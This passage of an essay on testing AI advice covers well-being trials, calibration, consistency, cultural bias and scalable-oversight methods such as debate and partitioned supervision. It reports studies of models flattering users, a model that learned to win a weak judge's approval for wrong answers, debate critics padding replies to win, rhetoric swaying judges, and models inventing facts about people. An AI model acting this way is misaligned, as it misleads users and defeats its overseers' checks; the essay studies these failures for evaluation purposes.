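| Well-being after two to three weeks, compared with the hobby group | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The hobby group also had advice to follow, because GPT-4o gave about two pieces of advice for every five exchanges even when the subject was someone's hobby. That group's rate of following advice was 59.5%, and discussing a personal problem instead raised the rate by 16 percentage points. These rates are self-reported, and someone who remembers a suggestion to exercise more may count a single walk as following it.

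*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) directly measured participants' donation decisions after they talked to an AI, talked to another person, or got no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human ones, but donation decisions did not vary between the three groups. Donating is quite different from dealing with a bad knee or a difficult boss, so this doesn't refute the 75%. But it suggests that a tester should look for records of what people did, such as a signed contract or a booked appointment.

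People in the larger trial followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as advice on small ones. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an article on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, gives the August figures as 64% for the most severe problems and over 65% for advice with high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because users don't seem to become more careful when more depends on the answer. Whether people were wrong to follow the advice depends on how good it was, which these percentages don't measure.

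According to the November paper's abstract, advice temporarily reduced well-being straight after the conversation, while according to its discussion section, the conversations temporarily boosted it. Well-being rose in both groups, but by 0.09 units less among people who discussed a problem than among those who discussed a hobby, so advice reduced it only relative to the hobby group. Since everyone had a conversation, we can't tell whether chatting caused the rise or people simply give happier answers the second time they fill in the same forms.

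### How much benefit the trial could have missed

At the follow-up, the advice group was 0.02 units behind the hobby group, with a 95% interval from 0.07 behind to 0.04 ahead. If a unit is roughly one standard deviation, as is common for scores of this kind, any average benefit of advice on a personal problem over a chat about hobbies was probably small, at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

But the hobby group also got advice, some of which may have helped them. Suppose that following a hobby suggestion, such as joining a walking group, raises well-being by 0.10 units, and that the conversations have no other lasting effect. The hobby group then gains 0.595 × 0.10, or about 0.06, on average. The advice group could gain 0.04 more, for a total of 0.10. Since 75.6% of them followed the advice, each follower would gain about 0.13. The trial might have found no difference even if personal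 advice did that much good.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 units at follow-up. Among people who had discussed hobbies, the difference between those who followed suggestions and those who ignored them was 0.17. Someone who is ready to make changes will probably both take suggestions and feel better soon afterwards, whoever makes the suggestions, so a tester has to compare everyone in each randomly assigned group, whether or not they followed the advice. An app company that surveyed only the users who took its advice would probably find a benefit even if the advice had no effect.

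Letting the model see people's details slightly raised both the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up, by 0.05 units. Even so, the people who got personalised advice ended up with about the same well-being as the hobby group.

Two or three weeks is early to measure the effects of some kinds of advice. A person who started applying for jobs the day after the conversation may not have had an interview yet. Most of the problems were also fairly mild, and settling a quarrel with a landlord would barely change a score built from questions about sleep, anxiety and work. The researchers partly addressed this by asking people whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, and the advice and hobby groups gave similar answers.

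The trial found little sign that an average effect of zero hid large harms to some people. On short screening questions for depression and anxiety, roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse, whatever they had talked about. But a filter had already removed replies that looked harmful. Without it, 73 people in the August version might have seen at least one such reply, and ordinary chatbots may not have a filter like this.

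The trial had no human advisers, so its results don't measure a capability gap between AI and people. Twenty minutes with a careers counsellor might also have left people no happier three weeks later.

### What longer use adds

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the person. People in every group rated their chatbot more competent and useful as the days passed, and became more inclined to take its advice.

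On the first day, people using the two personalised versions were less inclined to take advice than other participants, whereas personalisation had made people more likely to follow advice in the UK trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it feels presumptuous when a stranger already seems to know you. But the memory version had no stored information to use on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, report no measure of whether participants' relationships or well-being improved. Participants came to trust the chatbot more, but nobody knows whether that trust was warranted.

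A trial in Mexico found that an AI product can improve later well-being. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and an AI agent trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques, and the other half waited six months for it.

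The app improved mental health by an average of 0.29 standard deviations over the six months. Experts had forecast only about 0.13. Well-being was 0.32 standard deviations higher after one month and 0.24 higher after six. Half the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting for it.

The share of women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 10% in the last, yet most of the benefit remained. Angelucci and colleagues extended access from three months to six for a randomly chosen part of the group, which increased use by 39% but added no benefit. They think the women learnt habits early on, such as sleep routines and setting boundaries, and kept them up. A company that judged the app by how often people opened it would have concluded that it was failing.

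The women might have reported improvement to please the researchers. To check, the researchers told a random subset what result they expected, and this didn't enlarge the effect. The app also raised the share of women who had recently seen a therapist by about a third, but that explains only a small part of the gain.

Several differences help explain why this trial found a clear benefit and the UK one didn't. Distressed people have more room to improve than the general public. The women used the app for 242 minutes on average, twelve times as long as the UK conversation. The comparison group in Mexico got nothing for six months, while the British one had a pleasant chat, so some of the app's effect may come from having something friendly to talk to. Mindsurf also teaches coping skills that help many people and doesn't have to work out whether a particular woman should leave her job, so its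 success is weak evidence about an AI's judgement of individual interests.

### Designing a trial with a human adviser

To measure the capability gap between AI and human advisers by people's later well-being, a tester would recruit people who face a real decision, such as a job offer they must answer within two weeks. The tester would randomly assign each person to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. The human adviser should be someone people would otherwise have gone to, working under normal conditions.

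The tester names the outcomes in advance and publishes the list. If the advice does nothing and the tester checks 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level. Here the main outcome could be life satisfaction after a year, with regret and job satisfaction as secondary outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scales that ask how satisfied and pleased people feel from scales that ask about growth, meaning and purpose. A trial could include one of each, since a demanding new job might lower scores on the first and raise scores on the second. The paper also warns that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

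The number of people needed in each group follows from the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the trial would detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30, about the Mexican app's effect on mental health | 175 |
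| 0.20 | 393 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Many trials are too small to detect the effects advice is likely to have. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) quotes the abstract of a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app, in which 486 students at three US institutions either got the app or were put on a waiting list. With about 243 people in each group, the formula gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.25 standard deviations or more.

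Asking people how satisfied they are before the trial reduces the number of people needed, because the tester can adjust for each person's starting rating. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.6 would reduce it from 1,570 to about 1,005 per group. The tester would have to recruit more people than this to allow for dropout. In Mexico, 82% of the women answered the six-month survey, and if the same share answered after a year, the tester would have to recruit about 1,230 people per group.

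Many people in the group without an adviser will ask a chatbot anyway. If 40% do and benefit as much as the AI group, a true effect of 0.10 shrinks to 0.06, and detecting it takes about 4,360 people per group before adjusting for earlier ratings. Forbidding this group to use AI might improve their well-being for reasons unrelated to advice. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Those who stopped for longer spent more time with other people and became less lonely, partly because they asked people for help instead. It is probably better to let the group without an adviser seek advice wherever they like and record whom they asked.

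Comparing the AI with the human adviser requires the most people. If a counsellor's advice improves outcomes by 0.15 standard deviations and the AI's by 0.10, detecting the 0.05 difference takes 6,280 people per group, or 12,560 in all. Few counselling services could provide that many sessions.

A tester can save most of this effort by concentrating on cases where the advisers disagree. Suppose the AI and a counsellor both judge every case and give the same answer in 70% of them. If only the recommendation affects the outcome, it makes no difference which adviser a person listens to in those cases, so the whole gap comes from the other 30%. The gap there averages 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17, and detecting it takes only 565 people per group. To find those 1,130 people, the tester would need both advisers to judge about 3,770 cases. The tester then tosses a coin to decide which recommendation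 each person hears, and gives both in the same plain wording so that neither adviser benefits from being more charming. Tossing a coin is also easier to defend when two competent advisers disagree about what is best.

Because the follow-up takes a year, newer models will have replaced the one in the trial before the results arrive. But the tester can keep the case files and later ask a new model, which hasn't seen the outcomes, what it would have recommended. In each disputed case, the coin flip had already decided whether the person was advised to go or to stay. The tester can compare the people who got the advice the new model would have given with those who got the opposite. This tests the new model without another year's wait.

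## Testing confidence, consistency and errors across groups

Even if a trial showed that a chatbot's advice helps people on average, Nadia wouldn't know how far to trust a particular answer it gives her. A system that is right in 80% of cases overall may be right about nearly everyone in one country and little better than chance in another. It may also change its answer when she rewords the question.

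### Stated confidence

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To test this, evaluators ask the system for a probability with each answer. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on computer tasks, asked each model five times for its chance of success before each task, then averaged the five numbers.

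The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better, and giving 50% confidence every time scores 0.25.

Suppose two systems each judge 100 cases and get 80 right:

| System | Confidence | Cases | Right | Sum of squared gaps |
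|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 16.0 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 57 | 2.9 |
| B | 57.5% | 40 | 23 | 9.8 |

A's Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.126. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B's confidence also distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. If a counsellor is right in 70% of cases, whether easy or hard, handing her B's 40 uncertain cases raises the number of correct judgments from 80 to 85. A's confidence doesn't show which cases to hand over, and giving her 40 at random would lower the number correct from 80 to 76.

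Even strong models can be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its chances of resolving 87 open problems in mathematics, then had it try. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while giving 10% for every problem would have scored 0.09. But if you pick one problem it resolved and one it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it gave the first a higher probability. So a tester may be able to keep the model's ranking of problems and use past results to correct its probabilities, though nine successes is a small sample.

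A tester also can't assume that the most accurate model is the best calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of the 15 models was not the best calibrated, although two of the models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

These tests use questions with definite answers. When testing advice, the tester also has to specify which standard the confidence refers to, such as Nadia's considered choice or her later well-being.

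### Declining and asking

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining to answer scores 0. A system with confidence *p* in its answer should then answer only if *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* is above 75%. System A answers every case, gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and scores 80 − 60 = 20. System B answers only the 60 cases where its confidence is high, gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and scores 57 − 9 = 48.

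Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scores factual questions similarly. Right answers add to the score, wrong answers subtract from it and declining leaves it unchanged. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The best score about a year earlier was 13, on an easier set of questions (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). A model could reach 54 with 60% right, 6% wrong and 34% declined, or with 77% right and 23% wrong, so the score alone doesn't show how often the model guesses.

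An adviser also has to detect when it is missing information about the user, because people leave out important details. In *LexPilot* (2026), a study of legal advice in China, 16 students read about a real case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 87% of the key details, while the other students included 68%.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that LLMs can detect when a question is ambiguous but rarely respond with a clarifying question. They do so even less often when the prompt includes retrieved documents, whether or not the user's question is ambiguous.

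*The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tested this on personal advice, using 30 requests and ten invented people. Some prompts included facts about the person, and some included a list of six kinds of information the model might lack, such as the person's health, past attempts and feelings. The table gives the range across five models.

| What the model received | Missing facts mentioned per reply | Harmful advice | Replies with invented information |
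|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 1.8–2.6 | 5–19% | 0–1% |
| The list | 3.5–5.8 | 1–10% | 0–0.3% |
| Facts about the person | 1.1–2.2 | 2–13% | 4–12% |
| Both | 2.9–4.2 | 1–9% | 2–4% |

In one case, a 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer wanted a letter telling his doctor that he was refusing vaccines. Given only the facts about him, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter. When it was also given the list, it withheld the letter and asked whether he had spoken to his oncologist.

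Models given facts about a person should mention fewer missing facts, since fewer are missing. The invented information is more worrying, because it suggests that a model with partial information about a person makes up the rest. The list roughly doubled the number of missing facts that models mentioned, but that is expected from a prompt about unknowns. The drop in harmful advice is better evidence that the list helped, though an LLM judged the harm and stronger models have since come out.

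A simpler check is to remove one decisive fact from a complete file, such as the rent in Nadia's new city, and see whether the system asks for it. The test also needs complete files, to catch a system that asks even when nothing is missing.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

To test consistency, the tester makes one change at a time to the request:

| Change | Should the advice to Nadia change? |
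|---|---|
| She sends the same request again | No |
| She lists "stay" before "go" | No |
| She writes "a 40% chance I won't be happy there" instead of "a 60% chance I will" | No |
| She adds "I don't think I'm being selfish" | No |
| She adds that she has moved away twice before and come back both times | Perhaps |
| She learns that the rent is 9,000 higher | Perhaps, if money was the reason to go |
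| Her sister describes the same quarrel | The verdict on who is being unfair should stay the same, unless the sister adds facts |

The changes that might matter belong in the test because a chatbot that always recommended staying would pass all the others.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four older models who was at fault in 2,939 conflicts from Reddit. When they repeated a request exactly, the models contradicted themselves in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than repetition would produce. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24%. Some of that may come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each retelling. Merely asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 23%.

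The largest change came from giving the model the story without instructions, as a user might. The share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Another LLM inferred the verdicts from these replies, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on only two-thirds of them, but the drop is too large for errors in those verdicts alone to explain. A multiple-choice test may therefore reveal little about what Nadia will hear when she just describes her problem.

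A model's advice can also change with the wording of the odds. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Stating the same odds as the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the recommendation in 32% of comparisons. The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of comparisons. Most often, a model that was uncertain when it read the chance of success said "no" when it read the chance of failure. In a smaller test, putting the odds into one standard form before the model gave its recommendation reduced the rate of change from 34% to 7%.

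Repeating a request is also an easy way to measure a model's confidence. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, edits most often changed a model's verdict on the conflicts where it also gave contradictory answers. If a chatbot recommends "go" in six of ten attempts, the tester should treat the case as nearly undecided, however confident each reply sounds.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show how to test whether a model favours the user without changing the facts of a dispute. They gave two older models both sides' accounts of 60 disputes and swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". They also ran each dispute in both orders, so that a preference for the first account wouldn't distort the result. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but went against the user in some disputes,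 and telling it not to be sycophantic made it biased against users overall. Showing it the verdict of a fresh copy that had seen the parties labelled only by letters, such as Person D and Person Q, worked better. Christian and Mazor add that favouring one user doesn't make up for being unfair to another, so a tester should look at each dispute as well as the average.

When each party tells the story separately, the result can depend on whether the tester uses the model's ordinary chat app or the direct connection that software developers use. Klem and Peters (2026) tested both in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts from *ELEPHANT* (2025), the sycophancy benchmark that counts emotional validation. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties of blame.

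| Model | Developers' connection | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Clearing both parties isn't always a mistake, but that doesn't explain the gap between the columns. Klem and Peters can't tell which feature of the apps causes it. Most researchers test through the developers' connection because it is easier to automate, but Nadia uses the app, so a tester should use it too.

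### Accuracy across countries and cultures

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four LLMs, all now old, the circumstances and attitudes of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a conventional statistical model trained on other people in the same survey.

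The errors were larger in poorer countries and those with less internet use, probably because the models had seen less text from those countries. Among people with similar incomes, health and so on, satisfaction ranged by country from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted levels within half a point of the US. They overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia. They also gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three of the four gave too much to education. Telling one model that satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced its errors there but also shifted its predictions for Latin America.

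Advice can also go wrong across cultures by assuming values the user doesn't hold. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts indicated the user's country by name, language or both. On a scale from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), the advice averaged 0.76 points higher than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, perhaps because the models rely on an outdated stereotype.

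These gaps are rough estimates because AI judges scored the advice and a single survey question stood in for each dilemma. For example, attitudes to divorce represented attitudes to arranged marriage. A country's average is also a poor standard for one person's interests. In one dilemma, a woman writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, and advice to keep it may suit her well even if most of her neighbours would disagree.

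*CCD-Bench* (2025) gives mixed evidence that models are individualist. When models chose between pieces of advice in the styles of different cultures, the typical model picked the Nordic style about twice as often as it would have by chance, and no model picked the Eastern European style more than 8.2% of the time. Yet the models often justified their choices by appealing to loyalty to a family or team.

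A tester should check accuracy and calibration separately for each group. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to its judgments of all 200 people in a test and judges 160 of them correctly. If it is correct for 135 of the 150 people from one country and 25 of the 50 from another, it is calibrated overall but underconfident for the first group, where it is right 90% of the time, and overconfident for the second, where it is right 50% of the time. Such differences are hard to measure in small groups. With 50 people, the 95% margin of error around 50% is about 14 points either way, and narrowing it to 5 points takes nearly 400 people.

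Researchers can test whether the system treats people differently by country if they change only the stated country, just as the investment advice experiment changed only the gender label. This test can't show which version of the advice is better for the people who receive it.

### Rare and grave errors

In the 64-country study, the LLMs made their largest errors on people whose life satisfaction was 4 or below. The statistical model had the same weakness, which is common in forecasts that stay close to the average, but it was more severe in the LLMs. An adviser that mistakes a desperate person for a moderately contented one may do far more harm than one that misjudges ten contented people by a point each.

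In this invented example, 1,000 people ask whether to give their relationship another try, and 20 of them have a violent partner. A chatbot gives the right advice in 920 cases and a counsellor in 880, but the chatbot tells eight of the people in danger to stay, while the counsellor tells only one to stay.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Ordinary errors | Grave errors | Harm if a grave error counts as 50 ordinary ones |
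|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 92% | 72 | 8 | 472 |
| Counsellor | 88% | 119 | 1 | 169 |

As with the job offers, the more accurate adviser does more harm, but here eight of the chatbot's 80 errors account for most of it. The right weight for a grave error is uncertain, but the comparison doesn't depend on it being exactly 50. The totals are equal when a grave error counts as 6.7 ordinary ones, so anyone who thinks a grave error is at least seven times as bad as an ordinary one should prefer the counsellor.

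A random sample of 100 requests would include only about two people in danger, so the tester needs to collect such cases deliberately and report their results separately. Even if a system makes no grave errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/*n*. For 20 dangerous cases without a grave error, the limit is about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such cases.

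## Judging advice that no person can check

Almost anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong to send someone back to a violent partner, but most advice is harder to judge. Suppose a newer chatbot tells Nadia to take a job for six months, sublet her flat and then decide. Nadia wants to accept for good, her sister thinks she should decline, and a career counsellor would use the offer to get a raise from her current employer. If the chatbot judges Nadia's interests better than any of them, they are probably the ones who are mistaken; otherwise, the chatbot may well be. We can't tell which from their ratings, because all three would rate the advice equally low in both cases.

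Counting disagreements doesn't show whether the chatbot or the counsellor is the better judge. Suppose they disagree about whether 34 of 100 people should go or stay. That would happen if either one were right about 90 people and the other about 70, with unrelated errors. The chatbot would be right in 27 of the 34 disputes if it were the better judge, but in only 7 if the counsellor were.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls such problems "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but one of its warnings also applies to advice. If developers train a system on people's approval, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that people don't notice.

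Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges evaluate the work of a more capable system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on questions with known answers.

### Extending trust from cases with known answers

A tester can start with questions whose answers are hidden from the judges. If 400 people took a job on trial five years ago, the tester can give the chatbot and the counsellors each person's file as it stood on the day of the decision, then score both against what the 400 said later. Another design, called sandwiching, checks the overseers by testing whether people without expertise can judge the cases as well as experts when the system helps them.

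The people who most need advice often face choices with no such record. Trusting the chatbot on those choices means extrapolating, and the tester can first try the extrapolation where records exist. Suppose the chatbot predicts whether people are glad of their decision with 84% accuracy after one year, 80% after two and 76% after three. A straight line through these figures gives 68% after five years. If the tester then opens the five-year records and finds 67%, there is some reason to trust the method. If the figure is 55%, the tester shouldn't use the line to estimate accuracy after ten years.

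Even a successful rehearsal covers only one way for a question to get harder. Predicting further ahead is different from predicting for someone whose values will change, and there may be no five-year records for checking the second kind of prediction. The chatbot's score on checkable questions will also tend to overstate its accuracy on the rest, because the records of what happened to similar people that let a tester score an answer also help an AI get it right.

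Running more tests helps less than it seems to if the tests share a flaw. Ten studies that all use life satisfaction as the standard could all miss the same loss of autonomy. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining such related evidence an unsolved problem for scalable oversight.

### Splitting the advice into claims

Nobody may be able to judge the whole of the chatbot's advice to Nadia, but people can check parts of it:

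| Claim behind the advice | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rent will take about 9,000 a year of her raise | Fact | Look at listings |
| Her lease allows her to sublet | Fact | Read the lease |
| Her choir will take her back after six months | Forecast | Ask the director, then wait |
| Six months is long enough to learn whether she likes the city | Forecast | Follow people who made similar moves |
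| Finding out is worth six months away from her sister | Value | Ask Nadia |

This catches some errors with little effort. If the lease forbids subletting, the plan fails regardless of the other claims. But if each of the first four claims has a 95% chance of being true, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. A specialist can't look up the last claim. Checking the listed claims also can't reveal one that the chatbot left out, such as that the firm is about to close its new office.

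*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains the only direct test of this approach among studies of human judges. It used an AI pipeline to split answers about law, surgery and an invented language into single facts, check each by web search and combine the results. The pipeline was no more accurate than asking the model the question directly. The models were old, and newer ones may search and combine evidence much better.

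### Asking specialists what is wrong

A heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements. For each question with *K* options, the tester picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is the right answer or can be ruled out.

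A system that has the right answer never picks the ruled-out option. A system that is wrong picks it one time in *K* − 1, because the tester's random choice makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. If *A* is the system's accuracy and *q* is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then

1 − *q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), so *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

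Nadia has four options: accept the job permanently, decline it, try it for six months, or negotiate a raise. Suppose specialists rule out one option for each of 300 people like her, and the chatbot had recommended that option to 30 of them. The chatbot avoided the ruled-out option in 90% of cases, but its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the best one. If a chatbot is 70% accurate on questions with four options, the tester needs about 386 rulings to match the precision of 100 known answers. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the rulings rejected the best option, the estimate for this chatbot would fall from 70% to 61%.

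With enough rulings to match the precision of ordinary answers, Yin and colleagues estimated a small OpenAI model's accuracy at 90.6% on medical exam questions, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key, and at 63.7% on difficult science questions, compared with 59.5%. The method did badly on a small dataset of company reports to be sorted into 16 industries, where the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The researchers generated all the rulings from the known answers and used no specialists, so the results confirm the formula but don't show how reliable real specialists would be.

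Personal advice only partly fits the method. A lawyer can rule out the six-month trial if Nadia's lease forbids it. If the lease allows it, the trial can be wrong only because another option is better for her, and the lawyer can't judge that without comparing all the options. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of answer is reliable once the truth becomes ambiguous.

### Letting two models argue

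In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The counsellor might hear one model argue for the six-month trial and another for declining. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so the exchange reveals mistakes the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, where one model argues for one answer.

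In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific and technological topics. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

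The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so its members would have made about half of their gain by dropping their false beliefs and guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which is too small to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than guessing. But when Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before discussing it in groups, accuracy was 61.3%, which is hard to explain by chance. Among judges who were at least 75% confident, accuracy was 74%.

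AI judges benefited less reliably. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, several other models barely changed, and one very small model fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on tests with programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

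Debate can also make it harder for a model to fool its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the known answers. The method worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time.

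People can be influenced this way too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Slanted rhetoric from one side shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right, and only 30% of people could say which side had used it. The study included only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in an average debate. Speaking order had a larger effect, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

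For Nadia's counsellor, a single critique from a different model is probably worth having, because it is easy to get and she can check its factual objections. I would be much less confident in a verdict she reached by deciding which case was better argued.

### Judges who agree too easily

A judge who knows what the system recommended may give it too much credit. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer hard two-choice questions with the help of an old OpenAI model, after telling them it was right most of the time. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model scored 75%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

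Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though it didn't clearly improve their overall score. In a second study, 106 people read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because they gave it credit for every detail they could confirm. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer did about as well (73%, compared with 73% to 74%), and two of them beat everyone in the main study.

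An influential 2022 experiment found that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suspect that on factual questions, people mostly answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This improves on the model's answers only while people know things the model doesn't. Nadia's sister does, but that advantage may shrink once Nadia has told the chatbot her life story.

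The counsellor should therefore write down her own recommendation and reasons before she sees the chatbot's. The tester should also report how often the counsellor is right when the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot is right in 90 of 100 cases, a counsellor who always agrees with it scores 90% and catches none of its ten mistakes.

### When the argument changes the preference

A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of what the judge wants to be true, and a tester can run a program to see whether it works. The advice to Nadia has no equivalent check, because whether it is good depends partly on how much she values being near her sister, which a skilled debater could change while she listens.

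Mathematical guarantees for debate don't rule this out because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, they define correctness by human judgements. If an argument persuades Nadia that she cares more about adventure than about her sister, her new judgement counts as correct, just as her old one did. Her old one may not have been firm either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often form a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

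A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that debaters who must win honestly can still convey something else through their choice of true claims. A debater might correctly convince Nadia that she can afford the trial, but choose examples that leave her thinking that people who stay near their families are timid.

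Experiments on such questions have the same problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, so its researchers could measure what persuaded the judges but not how often the judges were right.

One precaution is to have Nadia write down what matters to her before the debate, then let the models argue only about facts and forecasts. This protects her from being talked into a preference, but it could also stop her from learning something that gives her good reason to change what she wants, as a weekend in the new city might.

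A tester can at least measure how much the presentation affects people's choices. If 60% of people choose the six-month trial when its defender speaks first, and 45% of a similar group choose it when its defender speaks second, the order alone determined the choice for at least 15% of people. The tester can also ask people again a month later. A preference that survives both checks is stable, but it could still be mistaken.

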